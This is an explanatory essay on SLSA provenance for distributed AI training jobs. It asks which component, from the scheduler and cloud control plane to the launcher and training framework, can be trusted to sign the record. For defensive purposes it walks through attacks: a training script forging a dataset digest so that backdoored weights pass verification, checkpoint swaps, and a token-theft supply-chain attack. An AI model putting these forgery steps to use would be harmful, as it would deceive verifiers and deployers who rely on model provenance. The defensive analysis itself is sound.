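# Which component counts as the build platform for a distributed training job

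## What a build platform is and how a distributed training job runs

In software security, provenance is a record of the platform, inputs and parameters used to produce an artifact. An artifact can be any fixed piece of data, such as a program, a container image (a program packaged with the libraries it needs) or the weights of a trained AI model. Whoever receives the artifact can compare the record with what they expected and reject the artifact if the two disagree. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, and signed provenance is one kind of attestation.

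The record is only as trustworthy as the party that signs it. For an ordinary program, that party is usually a build service such as GitHub Actions. A large AI training run has no obvious signer, because the job passes through a cluster scheduler, the cloud provider's control systems, a launcher script and a training framework, and any of them could write and sign the record. They differ in how easily someone could falsify the record.

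A signature alone establishes less about a container image than provenance does. Kubernetes, the open-source system for running containers on many machines, has signed its container images since version 1.24. *One Signed Answer* (2026), a post by Kubernetes contributors, explains that a valid signature confirms an image went through the official promotion process, but not how or from which source it was built. Projects can fill that gap by attaching provenance in the format of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public specification that defines build platforms and grades the records they produce. To check such a record, a person has to find out who builds each image, which identity signs for it, which builder the record names and which repository the source comes from, and few people do this in practice.

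In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) introduced a tool for signing machine-learning models of any format and size. They point out that the team that trains a foundation model is often not the team that deploys it, and that nothing on a public model hub indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its trainers intended. They propose signing the model during training and checking the signature at every use, which protects the weights from later changes. The signature does not by itself record the datasets, source code, frameworks and pretrained models used to produce the model, and the project was still only planning to sign datasets at the time.

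Someone who receives a small program can also check its build by repeating it elsewhere and comparing the results bit for bit. Repeating a month of training on hundreds of GPUs would cost as much as the first run, and parallel arithmetic on GPUs often gives slightly different results each time. Recipients of model weights therefore depend far more on the record of the build than recipients of small programs do.

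### How a verifier uses provenance

The verifier is the party that inspects the record, such as a company's software intake system or a package registry. Before any artifact arrives, the verifier needs a list of signers to trust. SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification describes this list as a map. Each entry pairs a signing key, or another signing identity, with a builder.id, the provenance field that names the build platform. The entry also gives the highest SLSA level at which the verifier trusts that pair. The verifier decides this level itself. In one of SLSA's sample entries, the builder claims level 3 but the verifier trusts it only to level 2.

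When an artifact arrives with its provenance, the verifier works through these checks:

1. It verifies the signature against the keys in the map.
2. It computes the artifact's digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint, and compares it with the digest in the record.
3. It confirms that the record is SLSA provenance and not some other type of statement.
4. It looks up the level for this signer and this builder.id, and falls back to level 1 if the map has no entry.
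5. It compares the builder, the source repository, the type of build and the parameters with the values it expects, and rejects parameters it does not recognize.

The pairing in the fourth check stops a signer from falsely naming a better platform as the builder. SLSA gives the example of GitHub, which can sign for GitHub Actions but not for Google Cloud Build.

Two attacks show the limits of this procedure. In the Codecov case, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage bucket from which users downloaded the product. Provenance would have exposed the file, because it did not come from the expected build. Swapping a finished checkpoint in a training cluster's storage is much like that attack. The SolarWinds attacker compromised the build platform itself and planted code that altered every build. SLSA's higher levels make such attacks harder, but according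 to its guidance, even level 3 does not cover a platform whose own insiders are malicious. A verifier who adds a platform to the map accepts that risk.

SLSA's maintainers think artifacts need signatures to show where they came from, even if access rules let only the training service write to the release bucket. They regard such rules as almost impossible to set up correctly and keep correct, partly because people nearly always end up on the access lists. They prefer to do the hard manual work of examining a few platforms, then automatically check every artifact those platforms sign.

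### The SLSA definitions

Version 1.2 of SLSA describes a build with a small set of terms. The right-hand column applies them to training.

| Term | Meaning in SLSA v1.2 | In a training job |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The system on which tenants run builds, with all the software, hardware, people and organizations that a verifier must trust for a faithful build | Depends on the choice of signer |
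| Control plane | The component that sets up each build and produces its provenance, under an administrator's management and outside the tenant's control | The point in dispute |
| Tenant | An untrusted user who defines the build's steps and its external parameters | A researcher, an automated pipeline or an AI agent |
| Administrator | A user with privileged access, who may be able to tamper with builds or with the control plane | Cluster engineers, and some of the cloud provider's staff |
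| Build environment | The separate context that the control plane prepares for the tenant's steps | All the machines and containers that run the job |
| External parameters | The independent, top-level inputs that the tenant gives the control plane | The batch script, the container image's name, the number of machines |
| Outputs | The artifacts that the build produces | Checkpoints and final weights |

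SLSA defines a build platform broadly, as a "transitive closure". It includes the component that runs the build, everything that component depends on to do its work faithfully, everything those things depend on, and so on. An administrator with a root password is therefore part of the platform, and so is the company that employs the administrator. This is why a product's name isn't enough to identify who built a model. SLSA notes that a particular installation of Tekton, a pipeline system that runs on Kubernetes, could be a build platform, but Tekton itself is not one. By the same reasoning, one company's Slurm cluster, including its machines and the people who run it, might be a build platform, but Slurm, the scheduler on many research clusters, is not.

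Under SLSA, how many builds or machines should share a builder.id is a judgement call. For example, GitHub runs some builds on its own machines and others on machines that customers supply. One identifier may be enough for all of GitHub's machines, since a consumer trusts GitHub to run them all, but each customer's machine might need its own.

The control plane is only one part of the build platform, so anyone choosing a signer for a training job must decide which component acts as the control plane and what else a verifier must trust along with it. The word "builder" blurs these distinctions because people use it for the platform, the build environment, the user who started the build, or a tool that the build uses. SLSA therefore avoids the word except in the field name. An engineer who calls the training framework the model's builder is using the word in the last sense.

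Under the definitions, the build environment of a distributed build is the whole collection of machines, containers and virtual machines that run its steps. A record of a training job therefore has to be accurate for every machine in the job, and tampering on any one of them is tampering with the build environment.

SLSA's build model also has no formal notion of source. It treats a reference to a code repository as an external parameter and the code the platform fetches from it as a dependency. Training data fits the same model, with the path to a dataset as a parameter and the data as a dependency. Even at level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort to list dependencies, so a record can meet every requirement and still omit some of the data used to train a model.

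SLSA grades provenance on its Build Track, where L0 means no provenance. Build L1 requires the platform to generate provenance automatically, but the provenance doesn't have to be signed. Build L2 requires a hosted platform, which runs on shared or dedicated infrastructure and not on someone's workstation, to generate and sign the provenance. Build L3 also requires that platform to keep builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing key out of reach of the tenant's steps. An L1 record is trivial to forge. Forging an L2 record takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one, and forging an L3 record requires exploiting a vulnerability, which is beyond most attackers.

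SLSA (2025) released version 1.2, which is still the current version, in November 2025. It is compatible with version 1.1 and adds a Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage source code. In late November 2026, SLSA still listed the next two additions, a Build Environment track and a Dependency track, as drafts. The Build Environment track could matter to training clusters because it aims to detect tampering with the machines that run a build, partly through hardware attestation. According to the draft *Build Environment track*, this is worth doing because hosted build platforms have privileged access to artifacts and to provenance signing, which makes them attractive to attackers.

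### One job, layer by layer

Suppose a company rents 64 machines with 8 GPUs each from a cloud provider to pretrain a language model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns from a large body of text. The company's infrastructure team runs the cluster software on the machines, and a researcher submits the job. The job runs one process per GPU, 512 in all, for 30 days, or 368,640 GPU-hours. As it runs, it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and training state, to storage that all the machines share. When it finishes, a separate deployment team picks up the last checkpoint and wants to know which code, data and settings produced it.

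Most software builds finish in minutes or hours, but a training job that runs for 30 days on 64 machines will probably have a hardware failure and restart from its latest checkpoint. That checkpoint is an output of one run and an input to the next, and SLSA calls such an input a dependency. The researcher may also want to change a setting halfway through.

The job begins with a submission command. On Slurm this is sbatch, which takes a text file, called a batch script, that contains the number of machines, the time limit and the commands to run. On Kubernetes the usual command is kubectl, which sends a description of the job to the cluster's central interface.

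The scheduler puts the request in a queue and assigns machines to it. In Slurm, a program called slurmctld does this from a management machine, and an optional backup takes over if it fails. The *Quick Start User Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, defines a job as an allocation of resources to a user for a specified time. Within the allocation, the user starts job steps, which are sets of tasks that may run in parallel. At this layer, then, the pretraining job is an allocation of 64 machines for 30 days, and the training runs inside it. An optional Slurm component keeps accounting records in a database.

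Each of the 64 machines runs a node daemon, a background program that carries out the scheduler's instructions. SchedMD compares Slurm's daemon, slurmd, to a remote shell because it runs whatever work arrives, reports the status and waits for more. The Kubernetes counterpart is the kubelet. The node daemon is part of the cluster software, but it runs on the same machines as the researcher's code.

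The next component is the container runtime, such as containerd, which unpacks the container image and starts the program inside it with some isolation from the rest of the machine. Slurm clusters can also run programs without a container. When a container is used, the researcher usually picks the image, and with it every library the training code will load.

The first program to start inside the container is usually a launcher. PyTorch, the most widely used training library, includes one called torchrun. A copy on each machine starts eight worker processes, gives each one its number and the network information it needs to reach the others, and can restart them after a crash. Teams often wrap this command in a shell script.

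Each worker process is called a rank, and the ranks in this job are numbered 0 to 511. Each rank handles part of the model, the data or both, and the ranks exchange results at each training step. Corrupted results from one rank can therefore spread to the others within a step or so, which is a practical reason to count all 64 machines as one build environment.

Each rank runs the training framework, typically PyTorch with a library such as Megatron-LM on top. The framework reads the data, computes the weight updates and writes the checkpoints. It has more detailed information about the training than any other layer, including the learning rate at a given step and the data files the job opened.

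Checkpoints go to a parallel file system or a cloud storage bucket. In a job of this size, many ranks write at once, each saving its own piece, so a checkpoint is usually a directory of many files, and its digest has to cover all of them.

| Layer | Typical software | Who normally runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Submission command | sbatch, kubectl | The researcher, a pipeline or an AI agent |
| Scheduler | slurmctld, the Kubernetes scheduler | The infrastructure team, or the cloud provider in a managed service |
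| Node daemon | slurmd, kubelet | The same party as the scheduler |
| Container runtime | containerd | The same party as the scheduler |
| Launcher | torchrun, often inside a shell script | The researcher |
| Ranks | 512 Python processes | The researcher |
| Training framework | PyTorch, Megatron-LM | The researcher, sometimes with a version that a central team maintains |
| Checkpoint storage | A parallel file system, a storage bucket | The infrastructure team or the cloud provider, with write access for the researcher |

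The cloud provider's control plane is underneath all of this. It consists of the systems the provider uses to create the 64 machines, connect them to the network and storage, and issue them credentials. The provider's staff run it, and neither the researcher nor the infrastructure team can change its code.

Four components are candidates for the role of builder:

- the cluster scheduler, which accepted the job and assigned its machines;
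- the cloud provider's control plane, which created the machines and, in a managed training service, accepts the job as well;
- the launcher script, which started the 512 processes;
- the training framework, which did the training and wrote the checkpoints.

The choice also determines which other components a verifier has to examine. SLSA describes a similar case, in which a hosted build service sends work to a machine the customer owns. If the service produces the provenance and uses the machine only for individual tasks, SLSA's requirements apply only to the service. If the customer's machine produces the provenance, they apply only to that machine. If both contribute information to the provenance, both have to meet the requirements. A training record that took its parameters from the scheduler and its list of data files from the framework would fall under the third case, and a verifier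 would have to trust the researcher's own code as well as the cluster.

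## How to decide whether a component can be the trusted builder

Verifiers accept only artifacts whose provenance matches their expectations, so an attacker with a sabotaged model also needs provenance that will pass. In SLSA's *Verifying build platforms*, a build with external parameters P would produce artifact X, and a build with different parameters P′ would produce artifact Y. The attacker wants provenance that falsely records Y as the output of P.

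In the pretraining job on 64 machines, P might be the reviewed training code at a particular commit, an approved container image and an approved dataset. P′ might be the same plus one data file that plants a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger phrase sets off. X is the model the company meant to train, and Y is the backdoored one.

An attacker can get the false pairing in two ways. One is to submit the approved job, whose record will match expectations, and tamper with it while it runs. The other is to submit the poisoned job and falsify its record. Tampering during the run is a much bigger concern in training than in ordinary software builds. SLSA suggests asking how long a compromised build environment could remain active, and for this job the answer is up to 30 days.

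A component that can serve as the trusted builder has to block both kinds of attack. SLSA's requirements for Build L2 and L3 boil down to four questions about it:

1. Is the component outside the tenant's control?
2. Does it have first-hand access to the facts it attests?
3. Is its signing key out of reach of the job's code?
4. Does the record include every outside influence on the job after submission?

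### Who the attacker might be

SLSA describes three adversaries, each with all the powers of the one before.

- A project contributor can start builds, choose their parameters, run any code inside them, and read and fork the official source. On a training cluster this is any researcher with an account, or an AI agent that can submit jobs.
- A project maintainer can also change the official source and the official build's configuration, and can start builds under the official project's identity. The lead of the pretraining team would be one.
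- A platform administrator can also run code on the platform itself, alter network traffic, read the control plane's keys and log in remotely to build environments, for example over SSH (secure shell, the usual way to open a command line on another machine).

SLSA treats remote login to a build environment as an administrator's power, but many research clusters let ordinary contributors open a shell on the machines running their own jobs. An assessment that treats these contributors as ordinary tenants will overstate the cluster's security.

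The four questions are mainly about contributors and maintainers. A component can pass them and still be open to an administrator, who can take the key or rewrite the control plane. For administrators, SLSA relies on organizational controls, such as two-person approval and audit logs, and suggests asking roughly how many employees have privileged access. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) treats the company that runs the training machines as a possible attacker, since that company could poison the data or skip steps to save money, and relies on trusted hardware to expose tampering. A verifier who also distrusts the company running the machines needs more than the four questions.

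### Is the component outside the tenant's control?

At L2, the control plane must generate the provenance, and the platform must have some safeguard that keeps tenants from tampering with it. SLSA sets no minimum strength for that safeguard because L2 aims to deter people who would face consequences, such as employees who could be fired. At L3, the provenance must strongly resist forgery by tenants, and the control plane must generate or verify every field, with a few exceptions.

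Whether a training component can be the trusted builder depends more on who can change its code or configuration, and whose account it runs under, than on who wrote it. For example, reputable engineers maintain PyTorch, but a researcher's script that imports it can replace its functions while the job runs.

One way for a component to qualify is to run no tenant code. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype training service that records each job's inputs, settings and outputs and signs that record. Users submit a dataset, a model and parameters through a web interface. They cannot open a shell or supply a script, and the service trains the model with a fixed workflow. The researchers argue that users who could run arbitrary code on the worker machines could falsify the record.

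Generating the record took about 0.4 seconds whether the job made 5 passes over the data or 100. But the tests ran on one computer with a single consumer graphics card, so they are weak evidence about jobs that span many machines. The service also supports only classification and regression in TensorFlow, and its operators would have to vet any new framework or custom script before anyone could use it. That would be impractical for a team that revises its pretraining code every week.

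Even a ban on tenant code is hard to enforce. A Keras model file can contain a layer that runs arbitrary code when someone loads the file, so the service has to load models in a restricted mode.

### Does it have first-hand access to the facts?

A component can be safe from tampering and still lack reliable information about the build. At L2, the data in the provenance must come from the build platform, except for the list of dependencies, which the tenant's code may supply. Either the platform generates the provenance, or the generator reads the data directly from the platform.

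*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six kinds of claim that a training record should contain: the data, the code, the software environment, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size), the hardware, and details of the run such as start time, end time and output digests.

A scheduler or cloud service can directly observe a job's start and end times and GPU type, as well as the image's digest if it pulls the image itself. It can reliably identify the code only if it fetches the code from the repository. If the batch script names a folder on shared storage instead, the record will contain only the folder's name, and the researcher can edit the folder's contents. Only the training framework can directly observe what happens inside the training loop.

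Tan and colleagues would sign these claims and bind them to the model's digest. That would show that nobody had altered the claims after signing, but the researcher's script could still have generated false claims. Experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases have a similar weakness. They log training runs in detail, but according to Spoczynski and colleagues, they typically provide only unauthenticated metadata.

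The component with the most detailed information is also the one the tenant controls. SLSA accepts that provenance from a control plane will be coarse in practice, and recommends making it more useful by moving settings out of the parameters and into files in the source repository. If the learning-rate schedule is in a configuration file at a reviewed commit, the control plane only has to record the commit, and the verifier can look up the rest. A file that lists the digest of every approved data file would do the same for the dataset. The recorded commit and these files establish what the job was supposed to do, but whether it did so depends on the reviewed code and on nobody interfering with the job afterwards.

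### Is the signing key out of reach of the job's code?

At L2, SLSA recommends that only the component that generates the provenance have access to the signing key. L3 requires this restriction, and the key must be in a secure management system that only the platform's own service account can use.

An attack in May 2026 on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, showed that "key" has to include anything that can obtain a signature. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the attackers compromised 84 package files across 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and the worm went on to infect more than 170 packages. It worked in three steps:

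1. The attackers proposed a code change from their own copy of the repository, and a badly configured workflow ran their code with the official repository's privileges.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, which the official release workflow later restored.
3. When the release workflow ran, the planted code searched the memory of the running process and took its identity token.

TanStack's releases used keyless signing, in which a build exchanges an identity token for a short-lived signing certificate. There was no long-lived key to steal, but the token alone was enough to get a certificate and sign. The resulting attestations had valid signatures and named the correct builder, repository and workflow, so a verifier that checked all of these would have accepted the packages.

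SLSA's maintainers describe npm's built-in provenance as L2. They say a verifier at L2 trusts each developer, since anyone who can influence the pipeline can compromise the build, while at L3 the verifier trusts the platform. An L3 platform would have prevented this attack by isolating the cache and keeping the token away from the build's code.

For a training job, the equivalent check is to list every file, environment variable and network service that a rank can reach, and ask whether any of them would let the rank get a signature in the builder's name. With 512 ranks on 64 machines, one misconfigured machine is enough to fail the check. The AIBoMGen prototype is weaker on this point than on the previous ones, because the worker machine that runs the training container also signs the record, and only the container's isolation separates training from signing. Vandendriessche and colleagues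 acknowledge that someone who escaped the container could compromise the process, and they suggest protecting the keys with hardware security modules.

### Does the record include every later outside influence?

This question belongs to L3, which requires isolation even between builds in the same project. Builds that overlap in time must not be able to affect one another, one build must not be able to leave anything behind that affects the next, and no build may put false entries in a cache that another build uses. On a cluster, two jobs from the same researcher often share a file system and the same permissions, so either could overwrite the other's data or checkpoints, much as the TanStack attackers used the cache.

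The remaining rule is that the platform must not open services that let people or programs influence a running job remotely, unless it captures all such interactions as external parameters in the provenance. SLSA's example is a build service that lets project owners debug running builds over SSH, which one owner uses to alter a build. At L3, the provenance would have to list the owner's access or actions among the external parameters, so the verifier would find parameters it did not expect and reject the artifact.

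The rule therefore permits a debugging shell but makes its use visible, which usually means the artifact is rejected. That is a serious loss for a 30-day run in which engineers expect to intervene. A verifier can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which interventions are acceptable, since SLSA allows a range of values for a parameter if every value in the range is safe. For example, it could accept a lower learning rate within stated limits, but not an open-ended shell session.

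If an administrator opens the same shell, the issue under SLSA is trust in the platform, and the verifier has to judge whether the controls on administrators are good enough. It is safer to record every session where the same engineers run the cluster and train models.

SLSA is less clear about outside influence that the job itself requests, such as when a training script checks a shared file every hour for a new learning rate. SLSA's isolation rule allows influence that the build specifically requested, and L3 aims only to make sure that a well-intentioned build runs securely. On this reading, the file is acceptable, and the record might omit it because SLSA doesn't require a complete list of dependencies. But SLSA also says that external parameters are complete at L3 when "there is no additional mechanism for an external party to influence the build." On this stricter reading, an unrecorded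 control file breaks the rule. The stricter reading is better for training because whoever edits such a file can steer a run for weeks.

### The signer and the builder.id

The four questions help to choose a signer, which SLSA calls the control plane. The builder.id covers the whole platform, whichever component signs. If the scheduler signs the record of the pretraining job, the builder.id still covers the node daemons, the container runtime, the cloud provider and the engineers with root passwords.

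Arguments about the "real" builder often confuse the builder.id with the signer. An engineer may say the builder must be the cloud provider because the provider could tamper with anything, while a colleague says it must be the scheduler because the scheduler accepted the job. Both can be right, since the engineer is talking about the builder.id and the colleague about the signer.

SLSA separates the builder from the signer so that one signer can sign for several builders. If a platform has modes with different security, each must have its own builder.id and should have its own signing identity, so that a less secure mode can't compromise a more secure one. For example, a scheduler that serves both machines where researchers can open shells and locked-down machines for release training needs two builder.ids and preferably two keys.

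The builder.id should also lead to documentation that states the builder's scope, the level it claims, and any fields other than the outputs that the tenant's code supplies without verification. Anyone judging an existing choice of signer can start with that documentation.

### Why the tenant may supply the output digest

SLSA lets the tenant's code report the names and digests of the outputs, even at L3. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* explains why a false digest does no harm. Suppose an attacker runs a malicious build with parameters P′ and reports the digest of the genuine artifact X, which the build never made. The verifier rejects the record because it pairs X with the wrong parameters, P′. The claim also isn't clearly false, since a build can produce any artifact by copying it from input to output.

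The attacker needs a record that pairs P with Y, so the false report has to come from a job with parameters P. Anyone who can make the approved job report Y already controls that job and could also have made it write Y.

If the pretraining job saves a checkpoint every two hours, it produces 360 in 30 days. The argument still holds for each digest, but some of its assumptions are no longer true.

A reviewer would probably notice a compiler that copied its input to its output, but training jobs do something close to this all the time. Every restart loads a checkpoint, and a job that resumes with no steps left may write the same weights back out. A researcher could put Y in the checkpoint folder, submit the approved code, and receive a genuine record that pairs P with Y. No digest is forged, but P omits the starting checkpoint. A verifier should therefore require the digest of the starting weights,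 which even an L3 record may omit, and should trace each restart to the record of the run before it.

Checkpoint names are another weak point. All the checkpoints share the same parameters, so only a name supplied by the tenant separates the final one from one saved in the second week. If the company ran its safety tests on the final checkpoint, swapping names could make an untested one look tested. The test results should therefore identify the checkpoint by its digest. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that participants in an industry meeting on software supply chains suggested attestations for individual training steps. These would help establish the order of the checkpoints only if something outside the job could confirm which step it had reached.

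It also matters when the digests are computed, because a checkpoint may sit for weeks in storage that the researcher can write to. If the control plane computes all the digests at the end of the run, it will hash whatever files it finds, including any that someone has swapped. The ranks, which run the tenant's code, can hash each piece as they write it. Their digests may therefore be better evidence than ones the control plane computes later, provided the job promptly sends them to a place the researcher can't edit.

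Some checkpoints can be recorded as byproducts instead of outputs. SLSA has a field for byproducts and advises using it only for files that are likely to be useful later and hard to reproduce. Checkpoints that took days of GPU time meet both conditions.

### A first pass over the four candidates

The table applies the four questions to the pretraining job. The answers assume a typical setup, and an operator can change some of them through configuration.

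| Candidate | Outside the tenant's control? | First-hand access to the facts? | Key out of reach of the job? | Later influence recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster scheduler | Yes, if researchers can't log in to its management machine as administrators | The request, machines and times, but not the data the job reads | Yes, if the key never leaves the management machine | Partly: changes made through the scheduler, but not shells or edited files |
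| Cloud provider's control plane | Yes, the provider runs it | The machines; the job's parameters only in a managed service | Yes, if no credential on the machines can obtain its signature | Partly: requests to the provider, but not activity inside the machines |
| Launcher script | No, the researcher supplies it | The training command and the ranks it starts | No, it runs alongside the training code | No, anyone who can alter the job can alter the launcher |
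| Training framework | No, it runs as part of the researcher's code | The most detail: data files, settings and checkpoints | No, it shares a process with the researcher's code | No, anyone who can alter the job can alter its logs |

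## Why the launcher and the training framework cannot vouch for the job

The launcher and the training framework both run as the researcher's own code, but an engineer who wants a full account of a training job might well choose one of them to sign it.

### How a launcher would produce provenance

PyTorch's launcher, torchrun, does not produce provenance, so a team would have to wrap it in a script that does. PyTorch's *torchrun (Elastic Launch)* describes how the launcher starts a distributed job. With a wrapper added, the pretraining job on 64 machines would run like this:

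1. The researcher's batch script starts the wrapper on every machine, and each wrapper starts torchrun with the same arguments. These include the number of machines, the number of processes on each, a job identifier that the researcher makes up, and the training script with its settings.
2. On each machine, torchrun starts an agent, a process that creates and monitors that machine's workers. The 64 agents find one another through an agreed network address.
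3. The wrapper records the command, the number of machines and the digest of the training script.
4. When the workers finish, the wrapper on one machine adds the digest of the last checkpoint and signs the record.

All of this runs under the researcher's account. The agent starts the workers as child processes, and on Linux a child process normally inherits its parent's user account and environment variables, including any password or key stored there. The training code can usually read any file that the wrapper can. Administrators can configure Linux to stop one process from reading another's memory, but that would not protect the record, because the researcher also chooses the container image and could put a modified torchrun in it.

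Sometimes the researcher wouldn't need to modify torchrun. Setting the environment variable PYTHON_EXEC makes torchrun launch the training script with a program of the user's choice instead of the usual Python interpreter. A researcher could choose a program that ignores the script and trains on something else, and the record would look normal unless the wrapper also recorded that variable.

In torchelastic, the part of PyTorch that restarts workers after failures, an agent controls the workers. The researcher controls the agent, so it is not a control plane in SLSA's sense, although a comment in PyTorch's source code describes it as "the control plane of torchelastic".

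The wrapper that signs also needs information from the other 63 machines. According to PyTorch's *SECURITY.md*, the library's distributed features are only for internal communication and, for performance reasons, include no authorization protocol. If the wrappers used these features to exchange that information, any process that could reach the job's network might be able to send false information.

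### Callbacks and experiment trackers

A framework callback is a function that the researcher registers with the training loop. The framework runs it at set points, such as the start of training or the saving of a checkpoint. The callback can read anything in the training process's memory, but the researcher's script runs in the same process and can replace the callback or change the values it reads.

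Many teams send these details to an experiment tracker, a service that stores the settings and results of many runs so that people can compare them. The tracker's server stores whatever the job sends, so its operator may not be a suitable signer even though the server is normally outside the job.

The library for MLflow, an open-source tracker, lets the caller supply a dataset's digest and computes one only if the caller leaves it out. This applies to all its data formats, including NumPy arrays and Hugging Face datasets. For the hosted version of MLflow that Databricks runs, Databricks' *Log Inputs* lists the dataset's name, digest and source as optional text fields in the client's request. If Databricks signed such an entry, its signature would show that someone with access to the run had sent that text.

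An honestly computed digest may also fail to identify the exact data a job used. For data in Spark, a system for processing large datasets on many machines, MLflow hashes the logical plan of the query that produces the data, because this is much faster than hashing the records. The digest may therefore stay the same when someone changes the underlying files.

Users can edit tracker entries after the run, too. Weights & Biases' *How do I update run config, tags, and notes* explains how to change a finished run's settings and display name without running it again. Users can also edit the summary of results that Weights & Biases keeps for each run. Databricks' *Update* lets a client change a run's status and end time. These features help researchers correct labels or add notes, but an auditor who later reads the entry should not assume that it matches what the job logged.

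### Forging the dataset digest

Suppose the company has approved dataset A for the pretraining job. An attacker who controls the researcher's account wants to train on dataset B, which is A plus one file that plants a backdoor. A callback in the training script records the dataset's digest and signs the record when training ends.

1. The script loads B and trains on it for 30 days.
2. The script gives the callback the digest of A. With MLflow, this takes one argument. If the callback insists on computing the digest itself, the script can direct it to the copy of A on shared storage.
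3. At the end, the callback correctly computes the digest of the final checkpoint and signs a record that pairs this checkpoint with dataset A.
4. The verifier finds a valid signature, a checkpoint that matches its digest, and the approved dataset. It accepts the model.

The signature is valid because the false digest was in the record before the callback signed it. Such a record is tenant-falsifiable, meaning the tenant's own code could have forged or altered it.

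SLSA does let the tenant's code report the digests of a job's outputs, because verifiers reject a record with a false output digest. That reasoning does not apply to inputs, since an attacker can use a false dataset digest to get a record that pairs backdoored weights with approved inputs.

The same forgery can get into a record that a proper control plane signs. Even at L3, SLSA allows the tenant's code to fill in the list of dependencies, which is where a dataset belongs. A cluster could copy the callback's digest into its own provenance, meet every L3 requirement, and still name dataset A in the record of a job that trained on dataset B. Before relying on a dataset digest, a verifier should check the platform's documentation for whether the tenant supplied it.

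Honest mistakes can cause the same mismatch. A researcher might copy a configuration file from an earlier run, change the data path and forget to update the digest next to it.

Code review alone cannot make the callback trustworthy. If reviewers have approved the script and its callback, the digest is probably right, provided that the approved script is the one that ran. The callback could record the script's commit, but a tampered script could falsely report the approved commit. A component outside the job therefore has to fetch the commit and start the script, and the verifier then trusts that component.

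### Why protecting the key does not help

An engineer might try to fix the design by protecting the signing key better. Putting the key in the job's container is the weakest option, because the training code can read it there and use it to sign anything, even after the job ends.

A hardware security module signs data without releasing the key, so the researcher cannot copy it. But the job must still be able to request signatures, and the module cannot distinguish the callback's requests from those made by any other code in the same process. The attacker in the example with datasets A and B therefore does not need to see the key.

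Keyless signing has the same limit. Sigstore, an open-source project, issues short-lived signing certificates. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a design in which the training workflow obtains a certificate tied to the identity of the workload or the developer, and the signature goes into a log that others can monitor. The log helps a company notice that a rogue insider has released a model in its name. It would not expose the forged dataset digest, because the expected job would have signed it at the expected time and under the expected identity. An identity token inside the job establishes which job requested the signature, but not whether the signed contents are true.

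It helps to run the recorder under a different account, with its own key, from code that the researcher can't change. The recorder is then part of the cluster's software, like the node daemon, rather than part of the launcher or the framework, and the verifier has to trust the infrastructure team that runs it. A separate recorder also captures less detail, because it can observe which files the job opens and which checkpoints it writes but can't easily observe what the training loop did with the data.

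### When a CI workflow submits the job

Some teams avoid launcher records by starting training from a continuous integration (CI) system, such as GitHub Actions, which runs a project's automated steps when its code changes. This seems to solve the problem, because the CI system can keep its signing key away from the workflow's steps and meet L3.

For the pretraining job, the workflow would fetch the approved commit, submit the batch script to the cluster, and wait. When the job finished, it would copy the last checkpoint from shared storage and compute its digest. The CI system would then sign provenance that lists the CI workflow as the builder, the repository and commit as the source, and the checkpoint as the output.

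Provenance from the company's workflow can be valid at L3, because SLSA's isolation rule does not stop a build from calling a remote execution service outside the platform's trust boundary. SLSA's sample list of trusted builders includes a GitHub workflow rated at level 3. A verifier with a similar entry for the company's workflow would accept the checkpoint at that level.

But the L3 rating covers only what the CI system ran, which was a submission command and a file copy. An attacker on the cluster could train on dataset B or replace the checkpoint before the workflow collected it. Every field of the provenance would still be accurate, because the workflow did start from the approved commit and output that checkpoint.

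SLSA's build model allows a build to be a "no-op" that outputs something without changing it, which is roughly what the workflow does to the weights. The checkpoint is a dependency of the workflow's build. The training was a separate build, which ran on 64 machines and has no provenance. SLSA requires only a best effort to list dependencies, so the workflow's record doesn't have to show that the checkpoint came from somewhere else.

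A 30-day run weakens the connection further. The workflow that submits the job may end as soon as the scheduler accepts it, and a second workflow may collect the weights a month later. Perhaps only a job number or a folder name links the two, and the second workflow would sign whatever the folder contained.

One could argue that the cluster is part of the platform that the CI record names, because SLSA's definition of a platform includes everything that a faithful build depends on. That reading is fair if the platform's documentation describes the workflow as training the model, but then the cluster must also meet the L3 requirements. If the documentation describes the workflow as submitting jobs and collecting results, the L3 rating is correct but covers only the submission. A verifier can settle the matter by asking which machines ran the training steps and whether the L3 assessment covered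 them.

The submission record is still useful because it links the request to a reviewed commit, which is better evidence than a researcher's memory of what they typed. The evidence extends to the weights only if the cluster produces its own provenance for the checkpoint and the workflow lists the checkpoint as a dependency. A verifier can then check both records, a step SLSA describes as optional.

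Provenance from a CI system covers the training when the training steps run inside the CI system's build environment. Sigstore's *model-transparency* demonstrates SLSA provenance for models with GitHub Actions or Google Cloud. This approach suits models small enough to train in such an environment, but not a job that needs 512 GPUs for a month.

### AIBoMGen, a training worker that signs

AIBoMGen, the prototype training service that accepts no user code, is the best counterexample to the claim that whatever runs the training can't be trusted to sign. Its records take the form of an AI bill of materials, a structured list of what went into a model. A scheduler assigns each job to a worker, which does the following:

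1. It downloads the dataset, the model definition and the configuration.
2. It trains the model in a container and collects details of the run and the software environment.
3. It hashes the inputs and outputs and signs a record that links them.
4. It generates and signs the bill of materials, uploads everything to storage, and reports to the scheduler that the job is complete.

The worker acts as the launcher and signs on the machine that does the training. This arrangement fails on an ordinary cluster, but it works here because users can send only files and parameters, so the operators wrote all the code that runs near the signing key. Users can read their own files in storage, but only the platform can write there, so a user can't swap a finished model before someone downloads it.

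Generating the record adds little to training time. When Vandendriessche and colleagues tested this on one NVIDIA RTX 3060, it accounted for about 3% of the shortest run (13 seconds of training) and less than 0.2% of the longest (231 seconds).

These timings varied the number of passes but not the amount of data, which determines how long hashing takes. In another of Sigstore's measurements, its tool signed a 14-gigabyte model in 2.1 seconds. At that speed, one machine would need roughly four hours to hash 100 terabytes of training data, assuming that the storage could keep up. That is less than 1% of a 30-day run, and many machines could share the work. The overhead is therefore not a strong argument against a signed record of a large job.

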